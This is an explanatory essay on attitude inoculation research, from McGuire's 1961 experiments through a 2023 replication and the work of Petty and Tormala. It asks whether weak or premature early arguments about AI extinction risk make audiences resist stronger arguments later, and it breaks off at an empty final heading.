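# Attitude inoculation and weak early arguments about AI risk

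## The claim that weak early arguments harden opposition

Attitude inoculation makes a person's view more resistant to strong attacks by first exposing them to a weakened attack along with a refutation of it. The social psychologist William McGuire named the technique in the early 1960s. On the podcast Opinion Science, the communication scholar Josh Compton explained that early contact with a weakened form of an influence protects people much as a vaccine protects them from a virus. Psychologists mostly use the technique on purpose. For instance, Stephan Lewandowsky and Muhsin Yesilada ran a large online study to test whether inoculating messages could keep people from believing Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation. The Psychonomic Society's *An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure* describes the study.

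The same process might also happen by accident and hurt the speaker's own cause. Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, fear that they are causing this. They worry that officials and the public will hear a poor or premature argument about the dangers of AI, hear it rebutted, and remember the rebuttal, so that they already have an answer when a better argument comes along years later.

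In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. On 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning.

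Some people who had worked to draw public attention to AI risk were uneasy that it had come so early. They guessed that AI able to threaten humanity's survival was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. The public had mostly heard that the danger was urgent, and Hinton had given a range of five to twenty years. In the scenario that worried them, 2028 arrives and nothing close to extinction has happened. People have enjoyed the benefits of AI and suffered the nearer harms that AI ethics researchers had warned of all along. The scientists and politicians who staked their reputations on the alarm look a little silly, and critics compare the alarm to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of resource exhaustion that they like to cite as a failed prophecy. But the danger is only then becoming acute, and advocates must persuade governments to act together just when officials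 best remember the last alarm.

The people who sketched this scenario still thought the 2023 push might prove necessary, even if such AI was decades away. They advised admitting publicly that nobody knows when it will come, not declaring the debate won, working with AI ethics researchers on shared aims such as licensing and outside evaluation, and planning for the embarrassment of politicians who had spoken up.

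The main reply was that visible progress would prevent this. Even if the dangerous systems are twenty or thirty years off, the AI of 2033 will do impressive things, people will sense that more is on the way, and few will mock the warnings of 2023. Those who had raised the worry granted that this was a strong counterargument, and plausible or even likely. Others disagreed, expecting people to use the new systems, profit from them, see no large-scale harm, and decide that the doomsayers had tried to slow down something wonderful. Still others expected a steady run of smaller harms, such as a suicide in which a chatbot apparently played a part, to keep AI from ever looking safe. The disagreement is about what people learn from years of growing capability without a disaster, since such years support the forecast that AI would become powerful but also seem to support the claim that powerful AI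 is harmless.

Gary Marcus restated the claim in 2026 but blamed exaggeration. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that the loudest advocates had oversold current systems by announcing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) was about to arrive. Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety. His main charge is that the overselling enriched the AI companies and made governments eager for their products, but he added that "we may wind up with a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI does come. The 2028 scenario doesn't require exaggeration, since the early case can be right about everything except how soon the audience expects to see the danger.

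### How the idea reached the AI debate

The idea predates the 2023 alarm about AI, and its first popular statements were about other subjects. *Measles and the Inoculation Effect* (2014), a blog post, presents it as a fear about one's own allies. The post imagines a man who doubts global warming. When a friend reminds him of last summer's heat waves, he answers that the past winter broke records for cold and decides that the whole idea is stupid. A third person then brings him climate data, the scientific consensus and the state of the ice caps, and he dismisses it all. In a footnote, the blogger worries about being the friend who cited the heat waves.

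Three days later, the blogger Scott Alexander published *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014) on Slate Star Codex. The essay brought the idea to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who write online about reasoning and who took an early interest in AI risk. Alexander described the inoculation effect as what happens when several weak arguments against a proposition leave a person immune to stronger ones. In his example, a Christian hears that Jesus is merely a copy of the god Mithras, learns from a history book that this is untrue, and trusts the next argument against Christianity less. According to Alexander, the lasting change is an unconscious judgement that atheists as a group say stupid things and don't deserve a hearing.

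Alexander was mainly criticising a habit of his fellow sceptics. They spent their time debunking homeopathy, creationism and the belief that the moon landings were a hoax, none of which they had ever felt tempted to accept. He feared that this was "vaccinating people against doubt" in general, so that they would approach every controversy with the confidence appropriate to dismissing homeopathy. The essay makes two claims, the second much broader than the first. The first, illustrated by the Mithras story, is that a bad argument makes later arguments for the same conclusion less persuasive. The second, illustrated by homeopathy, is that easy victories on one subject impair a person's thinking on unrelated subjects. Alexander limited the second claim somewhat, since he did not expect reading about lizard people to affect anyone's judgement of rival theories of the universe. He cited no experiment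 for either claim.

Rationalist writers later adopted the phrase "idea inoculation", which social scientists already used, and combined it with the idea of inferential distance. Acton (2017), in *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, describes a person's beliefs as a network in which some depend on others, and measures the distance between beliefs in logical steps. If belief D depends on B, and B depends on A, a listener who lacks A is not ready for D. The usual case for extinction risk from AI similarly depends on prior claims about how capable the systems may become, whether training gives them the aims that developers intend, and whether people could correct them afterwards. A listener who hears only the conclusion fills in the missing steps, perhaps from a film, and dismisses the result. When that listener later hears the full argument, it sounds like the one they already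 dismissed.

This adds to Alexander's account a case in which nobody has refuted anything. The listener remembers a poor version of the idea and thinks it is the whole idea. Some who adopted the phrase also noticed that the opposite can happen. Repeated exposure to a claim can make people more inclined to accept it, and a gap in understanding that neither side notices can lead the listener to agree without good grounds. Whether a hurried explanation leads to contempt or easy agreement may depend on the listener's initial inclination and on how much attention the idea receives.

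In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Zach Freitas-Groff reported in August 2017 that most people in the field thought only research was useful and that outreach, even to elites, should wait. The reasons he collected were mostly practical, such as the lack of a worked-out policy to ask for and the risk that regulation might bind careful developers and leave AI development to others. One correspondent compared the situation to working on climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff accepted some of this, but he doubted that approaching the public would backfire. He thought that careful and friendly outreach need not polarise people, and that its benefits could outweigh the poor explanations that would come with it.

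*AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that forceful, detailed advocacy could polarise the public over AI as it did over climate change, where half of the public grew more sceptical even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. This mechanism differs from inoculation, which needs an early argument that fails to convince. In the paper's account, the evidence for climate change was getting stronger while the public split.

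### Attitudes, resistance and the size of an effect

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to place themselves on a scale. Attitude certainty is how sure people are of their view. If two people both rate the danger from AI at 2 out of 7, one after long thought and the other after little, the second person's view will probably be easier to change. Counterarguing means producing objections to a message, aloud or in thought, while receiving it or afterwards.

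Resistance is a smaller change of view in response to a later message, so a message can raise concern now and still produce resistance later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups start at an average of 3.0 on the seven-point scale. The first reads an early case, meaning the weak or premature argument for AI risk that an audience meets first, and rises to 3.3. The second reads nothing. A year later both read a later case, a stronger argument for the same concern. The first group rises by 0.4, to 3.7, and the second by 1.0, to 4.0. The first group has shown resistance, since the later case moved it 0.6 points less. But it took the danger more seriously than the second group throughout the year in between, and the early case would have looked successful in a survey taken straight afterward.

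Psychologists commonly express such gaps as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 1.5 points, the final gap of 0.3 points gives *d* = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the higher group then score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. At *d* = 0.5, the figure is about 69 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales.

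### Three senses of "weak"

People who complain of weak arguments mean at least three things by the word.

- **Unconvincing to its audience.** Some engineers trained in machine learning have heard the case for AI risk from people without technical training and gone away unmoved, whatever the merits of the case.
- **Poorly supported.** Olson (2023), in *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'*, recounts how several news outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its operator, when an Air Force colonel had mistakenly described a thought experiment as real.
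- **Premature.** The extinction statement of May 2023 falls here if the danger is real but the evidence that would convince most people is still decades away.

An argument can be weak in one of these three senses and not in another. The drone story was baseless, but people who believed it had no reason to rebut it until the correction reached them. A campaigner against carbon emissions in 1900 would have been right but would have had almost no warming to point to. The remedies also differ. A clearer explanation may make an unconvincing argument convincing, and fact-checking can stop a baseless one, but better wording can't make an argument less premature. The first sense matters most for inoculation because people rebut arguments that fail to convince them, so "weak" on its own will mean "unconvincing".

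### The argument in five premises

The first four premises together imply that early arguments harden opposition by inoculating people, and the fifth makes this a reason to have held back. If any of the first four is false for some audience, that audience has not been inoculated, though it may still discount later warnings for another reason, such as an earlier warning about something that never happened.

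1. **The audience meets a weak early case while holding, or forming, a dismissive view.** Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, in *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era*, describe inoculation as protection against "counter-attitudinal" messages, those that run against what the person already thinks. Somebody who finds talk of AI extinction silly fits that description. Somebody who has never thought about the matter has no view to protect, so the early case would have to create the dismissive view and fortify it at once. People whom the early case persuaded fall outside the premise, as do people who never heard it.

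2. **The audience rebuts that case or receives a rebuttal.** A shrug is not enough. Compton, writing alone, names two ingredients of inoculation: threat, the sense that one's belief is vulnerable, and refutational preemption, the raising and answering of challenges in advance. In the accidental version the advocate supplies the threat without meaning to. The answer may come from the listener, like the man with his cold winter, or from a columnist or a rival expert.

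3. **The rebuttal lasts until the later case arrives.** In the scenario of 2023 the gap is at least five years, and it could be twenty or thirty. Something has to survive that long: the objection itself, a firmer certainty, or a low opinion of the people who raised the alarm. Meanwhile the audience goes on living with AI and may find new reasons, in either direction, to reconsider.

4. **The rebuttal works against a different, stronger argument.** A cold winter is some answer to a hot summer and no answer to shrinking ice caps. In the same way, the remark that new systems keep coming out and the world has not ended tells against a prediction of imminent doom. It does not touch a laboratory test in which a particular system deceives the people examining it. The premise requires that people use the old answer anyway, or that their earlier success at rebuttal makes them less willing to listen.

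5. **The loss exceeds what early advocacy gains.** In the invented example the early readers end 0.3 points lower, after a year spent 0.3 points higher. Which of these counts for more depends on what people decide during that year and what they decide after it. The gains also include researchers who join the field and officials who start preparing, and no attitude scale records those. There is a further difficulty over what to compare with. Had the advocates kept silent, the public would still have met weak arguments about AI. The drone story came from a colonel's mistake and the press.

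## McGuire's experiments and what inoculation requires

The fear rests on a mechanism that McGuire studied in laboratory experiments on American college students around 1960. Most psychologists who studied persuasion then wanted to know what made it work, but McGuire wanted to know how to prepare people to resist it. He and Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. Whether advocates can inoculate an audience by accident depends on which parts of that experiment produced the resistance.

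### The 1961 experiment

McGuire and Papageorgis needed beliefs that nearly everyone held and hardly anyone had heard attacked, which they called cultural truisms. They chose four statements about health: that people should brush their teeth after every meal, that mental illness is not contagious, that penicillin has been almost wholly beneficial, and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early. Students marked their belief in each statement on a 15-point scale, where 1 to 3 meant "definitely false" and 13 to 15 meant "definitely true". According to Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, more than 75 per cent of the students tested marked 15.

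The experiment had two sessions. McGuire and Papageorgis presented the first as a test of verbal and analytical skill, in which students worked through several truisms. Some truisms got a supportive defence, which only gave reasons for the belief. Others got a refutational defence, which stated arguments against the belief and answered them. Some students read these defences as finished essays, with or without underlining the crucial clauses. Others had to write the arguments themselves, with or without an outline. Two days later, the students read essays that attacked the truisms at full strength, then rated their belief in the truisms on the scale. For comparison, McGuire and Papageorgis attacked some truisms without defending them first. They neither defended nor attacked others, to measure the baseline level of belief.

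Vinson reports that truisms that were neither defended nor attacked scored 12.62 on average. One attacking essay lowered undefended truisms to 6.64, below the middle of the scale. Truisms with supportive defences fell almost as far, to 7.39, and the difference from 6.64 could be due to chance. Truisms with refutational defences fell only to about 10.3, so the refutations prevented roughly three-fifths of the drop.

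Before the attack, the supportive defences had seemed more effective. Students who had only read or written in favour of a truism averaged about 14.3, compared with about 13.9 for those who had worked through refutations. McGuire later called this the "paper tiger" effect, in which a person who has heard only reasons for a belief holds it with great confidence but gives it up easily.

Reading a refutation protected belief better than writing one. After the attack, readers' belief scores were about 11.3 and writers' were about 9.3. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, notes that the students wrote little and wrote badly. Without an outline, about half of them produced at most one argument. Even so, the writers scored well over two points higher than students who faced the attack with no defense.

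Psychologists call a refutation passive when somebody else supplies it and active when the person has to produce it. According to Vinson, McGuire found in a later experiment that reading a refutation prepared people better for an attack that reused the refuted arguments, while writing one prepared them better for an attack with different arguments. His explanation was that people who meet an objection without a ready answer stay motivated to look for support and keep collecting it after the session ends. This is relevant to AI risk because people who hear a clumsy argument for it often have to work out the reply alone.

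### Truisms and threat

McGuire used truisms because he assumed that people defend their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. A belief protected in this way resembles an animal raised in a germ-free environment, which looks healthy but has no immunity. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, a companion experiment with 168 students, McGuire gave a similar explanation for why supportive defences did poorly. In his account, students who had never heard anyone question toothbrushing thought that a defence of it laboured the obvious, and had no motive to take it in.

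Threat, in McGuire's sense, is the feeling that one's own belief is vulnerable, and it motivates a person to defend that belief. It is separate from danger in the outside world. A film about murderous robots may frighten viewers without threatening their beliefs in this sense, because their opinions about AI still feel secure. A dry remark from a respected engineer can be a threat without frightening anyone if it unsettles those opinions.

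McGuire and Papageorgis tested the idea in 1962 by warning some students of a coming attack. Belief after the attack averaged 11.67 with the warning and 10.93 without it. According to Vinson, the whole gain came from students who had received supportive defences. That fits McGuire's account, since those students had no reason to pay attention until the warning gave them one.

Later evidence is mixed. According to *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (2021), researchers did not measure threat consistently until the late 1980s, and they now dispute how much it matters. In *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), messages meant to protect people's New Year resolutions made participants feel that their resolutions were vulnerable, but did not protect their attitudes, confidence or intention to carry on. Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis of experiments on warnings, *Forewarned and forearmed* (2003), found that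 the effect depended on how much people cared about the topic. People who expected a persuasive message strengthened their existing view on topics that involved them, but on topics that mattered less to them, they shifted towards the message before it came. An official who regards AI extinction as a side issue might therefore respond to such a warning by shifting slightly towards the opposing view.

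### The replication

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reported the first direct replication of the 1961 experiment. A replication was useful because McGuire and Papageorgis had reported too few statistics for later researchers to calculate the size of the original effect. Fransen and her team preregistered their plan and reused McGuire's materials where they could.

Fransen and colleagues first had difficulty with the truisms. In a pilot test with 56 students, the original statements had average scores from 6.25 to 11.73, below the 13 the researchers required to call a statement a truism. They kept the penicillin statement, reworded to cover antibiotics, and added a modern one, "It is of great importance to invest in education".

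They recruited students at three Dutch universities and randomly assigned them to three groups. The inoculation group read essays of 700 to 800 words that raised and then refuted arguments against both truisms. A second group read essays of the same length that only supported the truisms, and the control group read nothing. All three groups then marked the 15-point scale. Two to seven days later, they read strong attacks on both truisms and marked the scale again. The analysis included 679 of the 1,331 students who started. The rest had taken part more than once, dropped out, missed the time window, or scored below 10 on at least one truism in the first session.

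| Group | Belief before attack | Belief after attack | Average drop | Drop on antibiotics | Drop on education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 3.04 |
| Supportive defence | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 2.59 |
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.74 |

Inoculated students lost less belief than either of the other groups, with an advantage of about *d* = 0.4 over no treatment and a little under 0.6 over the supportive defence. Inoculation prevented somewhat more than a third of the loss seen in untreated students, compared with three-fifths in 1961. Because the inoculated group started slightly lower, it finished only 0.6 points above the untreated group on a 15-point scale. The effect is real, but a single essay still lowered inoculated students' belief by 1.4 points.

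Results also differed by topic. Inoculation clearly beat no treatment on education, but on antibiotics the gap was 0.34 points, which could easily be chance, though inoculation still beat the supportive defence. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, by then more than sixty years old, may have lost credibility, and that students may have found it hard to judge antibiotics without information. Both explanations are plausible.

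Before any attack, inoculated students also believed the truisms slightly less than the supportive group did (12.91 against 13.38). The control group fell between them and did not differ reliably from either. McGuire had seen the same pattern in his companion experiment, where belief was 12.44 without any message, 13.48 after a supportive defence and 11.30 after a refutational one. He concluded that a defence's immediate effect on belief is a poor guide to the resistance it creates. Opinion polls taken soon after a burst of publicity about AI are likewise a poor guide to how well people's views will resist later counterarguments.

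The exclusion of students who scored below 10 also matters, because Fransen and colleagues applied it after the treatment. Students who stopped believing a truism after reading an inoculating essay were therefore excluded. The three groups ended up similar in size (233, 234 and 212), so the rule probably did little to distort the comparison. But the published figures describe resistance among people whom the weakened attack had failed to persuade. Early arguments for AI risk also persuade some people, and an estimate of their overall effect has to include those people.

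Agreement with the truisms had begun to weaken long before 2023. When Vinson tested the toothbrushing statement in 1978, students marked 15 on only 20 of 80 scales. In 1968 Foster had questioned whether the beliefs were ever as sheltered as McGuire supposed. She gave psychology students five minutes to write arguments against a mixture of truisms and more contested statements, and they produced about as many against the truisms as against the other statements. The students had presumably already met some doubts about the truisms.

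### Mapping the experiment onto AI risk

In the AI version, the protected view is dismissive, for instance that talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction. McGuire protected sensible beliefs about health, but the method doesn't require the belief to be correct. At the end of the companion experiment, McGuire told his students that he had prepared the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes", without any necessary regard for the evidence. The method works just as well in the other direction. Someone already worried about AI who hears a poor objection to that worry refuted should become harder to reassure.

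A dismissive view of AI risk is hardly a truism, since people argue about it in newspapers and parliaments, but the assumptions underneath it come closer. Many people have probably never heard anyone dispute that a machine does what its makers designed it to do, or that somebody can always switch it off. Like the health beliefs in McGuire's 1961 experiments, these assumptions are common and people have had little practice defending them. On his account, they should fall easily to a strong first attack and gain the most resistance from a weak attack that somebody promptly answers. Advocates who fear inoculation have most to lose with audiences that have heard only reassurance, because a strong first argument moves those audiences furthest.

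In McGuire's experiments, the weakened attack appeared in a message written to defend the belief. McGuire opened his refutational essays by stating that the belief was obviously true, that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it, and that it would be wise to know the fallacies in them. In the AI debate, the audience hears the weak argument from an advocate who means it and is trying to persuade them, usually at greater length than McGuire allowed and without an introduction that calls it misguided.

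McGuire put the refutation in the same essay as the objection. Outside the laboratory, the refutation of an advocate's argument may come weeks later or never, and until then the argument will persuade some people. The closest match to McGuire's 1961 treatment is therefore an article by a sceptic who summarises the case for AI risk in two sentences and spends the rest of the page answering it. Readers who learn of the danger from such articles receive much the same treatment, even if no advocate has made a weak argument.

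In the laboratory, McGuire's students had to read the later attack. He warned that his findings might not carry over to cases where people chose what to read, or where the attack came from friends or from an authority who was physically present. A minister who has already dismissed AI risk can decline the next briefing on it. Declining would also be a way of resisting, but an experiment that makes everyone read the briefing cannot measure it.

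### A weakened attack need not be a bad argument

McGuire's weakened arguments were reasonable ones that he stated briefly and then refuted at length. In the companion experiment, the refutational essay on annual check-ups mentioned the objections that routine visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. One version of the later attack used the same two objections, developed in detail and backed with what looked like factual information. People who fear accidental inoculation, by contrast, usually blame the quality of the early argument.

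If a campaigner makes a confused argument about AI and nobody answers it, the audience has received no refutation and has little reason to feel that its view is under threat, so the theory gives no grounds for expecting resistance. But if a careful researcher gives a journalist a sound argument, and the journalist prints one line of it followed by a confident rebuttal, readers get nearly the same treatment as McGuire's subjects. Polishing the argument would not help, because the danger came from how much space each side received.

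One could defend the original worry by pointing out that bad arguments are easier to refute, so more listeners will refute them unaided, and the experiments with written defences suggest that active refutation protects. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) reports from Banas and Rains's survey of the experiments that inoculation works whether the recipient or the messenger supplies the refutation. This reply is reasonable, but McGuire's students wrote refutations because an experimenter asked them to, and half of those without an outline managed at most one argument. Nobody asks people who hear a weak argument about AI on the radio to refute it, and many of them won't try.

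### People without a view to protect

Compton and colleagues say that an inoculation treatment can be designed only for people who already hold the attitude it is meant to protect. On this strict reading, a poor argument that AI could cause extinction, followed by a rebuttal, could not inoculate an official who has no opinion on the question.

Other researchers have tried to relax the restriction. Pryor and Steinfatt argued in 1978 that McGuire had misread his own analogy. A person who has had chickenpox can still benefit from a measles vaccine, so they reasoned that a belief may have been attacked before, as long as it has not yet faced the attack it is being inoculated against. They repeated his procedure with beliefs at three levels of acceptance. The lowest level ran from 7 to 9 on the 15-point scale, about where an undecided person would stand. According to Vinson, refutational defences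 protected these beliefs immediately and a week later, provided that the attack used the arguments already refuted. Supportive defences did not protect them.

At the top of the scale, the results departed from McGuire's. Every kind of defence gave complete resistance, including the supportive one that had failed in 1961. Pryor attributed this to students already knowing arguments on both sides and needing no extra reason to pay attention. McGuire had predicted something similar. He wrote that on openly controversial matters people would be keener to use supportive material and might even avoid refutations, which would remind them how strong the other side was. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), working on a controversial issue in marketing, found that all their defences conferred resistance but that refutation still did better than direct support. Since AI risk is controversial, the safest reading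 is that refuting an early case can protect a dismissive view, but may have less advantage over plain reassurance than it had with toothbrushing.

Some researchers also inoculate people who already oppose the view the researchers want to protect. They call this therapeutic inoculation, by analogy with treating a disease the patient already has, as opposed to prophylactic inoculation, which is like preventing one. Compton (2020), in *Prophylactic versus therapeutic inoculation treatments for resistance to influence*, treats this as a question about the limits of the theory, including whether its name fits. The question arose from a 2007 study by the communication scholar Michelle Wood, who is not the Wood of the work on warnings. She gave the same message to people who favoured agricultural biotechnology, people who opposed it and people with no firm opinion. The message raised health and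 environmental worries about the technology and answered them. All three groups then proved more resistant to an attack on biotechnology than people who had not seen the message.

For somebody with no opinion, a message that defends biotechnology is mainly an argument in favour of it, so Wood's result may not show that a rebuttal of AI risk would make undecided officials resist later arguments. Fransen and colleagues criticise many inoculation studies for measuring attitudes only after the attack, which makes it impossible to tell whether the treatment changed people's minds directly or made them resist. In an invented example, two officials start at 8 on a 15-point scale of concern about AI. One hears an early argument for AI risk and its rebuttal, decides that the whole thing sounds overblown, and drops to 7. Later both hear a strong argument, and each rises by 2 points, to 9 and 10. The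 official who heard the rebuttal ends up less concerned, but showed no resistance to the strong argument, which moved both officials equally.

If rebuttals merely lower concern, a good later argument keeps its full effect and advocates can raise concern again, but if rebuttals also create resistance, each later argument persuades people less. Distinguishing the two requires measuring belief both before and after the later argument. The 1961 design did this, so it is more useful for this question than many of its successors.

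Officials seldom receive an inoculating essay, but colleagues do press them in meetings to justify their positions. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, tested a similar situation. One group discussed a contested belief and defended it against a written attack, while another only discussed it. The first group resisted better than a control group, but not significantly better than the discussion-only group. This does not prove that the attack added nothing, but it is consistent with discussion alone firming up a view. In that case, a department that discussed AI risk and agreed to set it aside could become harder to persuade without ever having heard a weak argument from an advocate.

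## Counterarguing and certainty after a weak argument

McGuire gave his students a refutation to read or told them to write one, but most people who hear a poor argument about AI get neither the text nor the instruction. Whether the second premise holds for them depends on what they think in reply, and on whether that makes them surer of their existing view.

### The listener's own replies

Psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s mostly assumed that a message persuades people to the extent that they learn its content. Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, pointed out that the evidence fitted this badly. Among people tested at the same interval after a message, those who remembered more of it were only slightly more persuaded, if at all. He proposed that persuasion depends instead on people learning their own reactions. A listener relates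 the message to what he already knows and feels, and so rehearses thoughts that the speaker did not supply. Greenwald called these thoughts cognitive responses. Favourable ones lead to persuasion, and hostile ones can lead to backlash, a shift away from the position the speaker argued for.

In one of his experiments, students read six arguments for American foreign aid and six against. Some memorised only the arguments for it and others only those against. They recalled an average of 3.0 of the arguments they had worked on and 0.3 of the rest, yet the two groups' opinions of foreign aid did not differ then or a week later. In another experiment, Greenwald and Rosita Albert asked about 180 students to improvise five arguments for either specialised or general undergraduate education, assigning the side at random. Each student then studied arguments that another student had improvised for the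 opposite side. Twenty minutes later, the students leaned towards the side they had argued for and remembered far more of their own arguments than of the other student's.

A listener who thinks up an objection to an argument about AI will therefore probably remember the objection better than the argument. But Greenwald, like McGuire, told his students to think up objections, and a listener who isn't told to may not bother.

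### When the quality of an argument matters

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the idea into an account of when people think carefully about arguments. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had 145 University of Missouri students listen to a recorded speech arguing that all seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. They varied three factors independently.

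To vary how much the students cared, the researchers told half of them that the change might come the following year and the other half that it would come in ten years, after they had left. They attributed the speech either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. They also wrote two versions, each with eight arguments. The strong version relied on statistics, such as the recovery of test scores at universities that had adopted the exam. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic job.

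The table gives the students' average attitude towards the exam in standardised scores, where a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Eighteen other students, who heard no speech, averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would start | Source of the speech | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
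| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, and the source made almost no difference. Among students who would never take it, the source made a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and the arguments only about 0.3. How well students remembered the arguments was almost unrelated to whether they accepted them, as Greenwald would have expected. Three of the four groups that heard weak arguments agreed less than the students who had heard nothing, but those gaps could easily be chance, so the weak speech mostly just failed to persuade.

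The difference between an exam next year and one in ten years resembles a dispute about AI timelines. A minister who believes that dangerous AI is decades away has less reason to work through an argument about it and more reason to judge it by who is speaking. He will also produce few objections of his own, so a weak argument is less likely to inoculate him by accident than an official who must decide on a bill this session. This extrapolates from an exam to a catastrophe. Petty and colleagues also measured only agreement, which would not show whether a listener who rejected an argument and kept the same opinion now held it more firmly.

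### Certainty after resisting

*Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Petty, 2004) describes a series of experiments from 2002 that looked for this. Tormala and Petty told undergraduates that their university was considering a comprehensive exam and wanted to know how students felt about it. Two groups read the same message, which argued that the exam would bring better grades, higher starting salaries, a place in a national trend and a chance to compare scores with students elsewhere. The students listed their counterarguments, then reported their attitude to the exam and how certain they were of it.

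The two groups differed only in what the experimenters told them about the message. They told one group that it contained the strongest arguments the university could come up with. They told the other that it contained weak arguments, because they wanted reactions to every kind of point that might come up. A control group heard about the proposed exam, read an unrelated article and listed no counterarguments.

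Opinions of the exam hardly differed between the three groups, so the students had resisted. In the first experiment, certainty averaged 5.10 in the control group, 6.16 among students who thought they had resisted strong arguments, and 4.33 among those who thought they had resisted weak ones. The difference between the last group and the control group was not reliable. In the second experiment, certainty averaged 4.83 in the control group, 5.39 after the "strong" message and 4.78 after the "weak" one. Resisting a "strong" message raised certainty by about *d* = 0.57 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. It also strengthened the correlation between students' opinions and how they intended to vote on the exam, which was 0.89 after the "strong" message, 0.72 after the "weak" one and 0.68 in the control group.

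In another experiment in the series, the students spent about fifteen minutes on an unrelated task and then read a second message in favour of the exam, with different arguments. Those who thought they had withstood strong arguments the first time barely changed their attitudes, while those who thought they had withstood weak ones changed as much as the control group. This resembles the situation that worries AI safety advocates, in which an early case fails and a different one follows. In this experiment, an early case that people thought was weak did not measurably weaken the effect of the later one.

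Tormala and Petty explain the result by what people infer from their own resistance. People who resist good arguments conclude that their opinion is probably right, since otherwise they would have changed their minds. Resisting poor arguments tells them nothing, because they would have done so whether they were right or wrong. The students' counterarguments support this explanation, because they did not differ between the two groups in number, quality or focus. The inference also requires people to believe that they resisted, and certainty did not change when the experimenters led students to think that they had not.

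These results are hard to reconcile with McGuire's finding that writing a refutation prepares people for new arguments. The students who thought the message was weak had practised refuting it as much as the others had, but this did not help them resist the next attack. Tormala and Petty attribute their effect to a different process from inoculation. Fifteen minutes may also have been too short for the students to gather the further support that McGuire described.

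### Experts, effort and bad performances

In two experiments that Tormala and Petty reported in 2004, people became more certain of their own view after counterarguing a message from an expert, but not after counterarguing one from a source with little expertise. This happened even when nobody had told them to counterargue, which makes it more relevant to ordinary life than the earlier experiments. But the effect appeared only among people who were thinking hard about the message. Two further studies found the same restriction, one by asking people how much thought they had given the message and the other by comparing people who generally enjoy thinking with people who don't.

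Resisting an argument can also leave people less certain of their own view. Tormala and Petty recorded students' certainty about the exam before they read anything, then had them type counterarguments into a computer. The computer displayed a random rating, telling students that their counterarguments were strong or weak compared with other students'. Attitudes to the exam did not change, but students who thought they had argued badly became less certain, while those who thought they had argued well stayed at about 7 on a nine-point scale. Attitudes also predicted students' intentions less well when they thought they had argued badly. The correlation between attitudes and the number of phone calls students were willing to make on behalf of the exam was 0.42 among those who thought they had argued well and 0.16, which could be due to chance, among those who thought they had argued badly. By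 2006, Tormala, Joshua Clarkson and Petty had run four experiments of this kind, and found that people who believed they had resisted badly were also easier to persuade with the next message, so an argument that fails to persuade can still help a later one.

Derek Rucker and Petty studied people who tried to counterargue and failed in 2004. According to Tormala and Petty's summary, people who tried to refute an extremely compelling message but were persuaded by it were more certain of their new view than people who simply considered the message and changed their minds just as much. The first group had looked for flaws and found none, so they had better grounds for thinking there were none. A sceptic who tries and fails to refute the case for AI risk may likewise become a firmer ally than someone who accepted it without trying to refute it. This requires an argument strong enough to survive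 the attempt, so it doesn't help an advocate with a weak one.

In the same book, Fuegen and Brehm describe a similar pattern in people's feelings. They showed people a photograph of slaughtered chickens in almost black and white, muted colours or bright colours, and asked how much they enjoyed eating chicken. People who saw the muted version reported more enjoyment than people who saw the almost black-and-white version or no picture, and people who saw the bright version reported less. The moderate challenge seems to have provoked a defence that the weakest one did not. This is only suggestive, because each group had about ten people and viewers did not rate the pictures in the order the experimenters intended.

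### Replication, and an election

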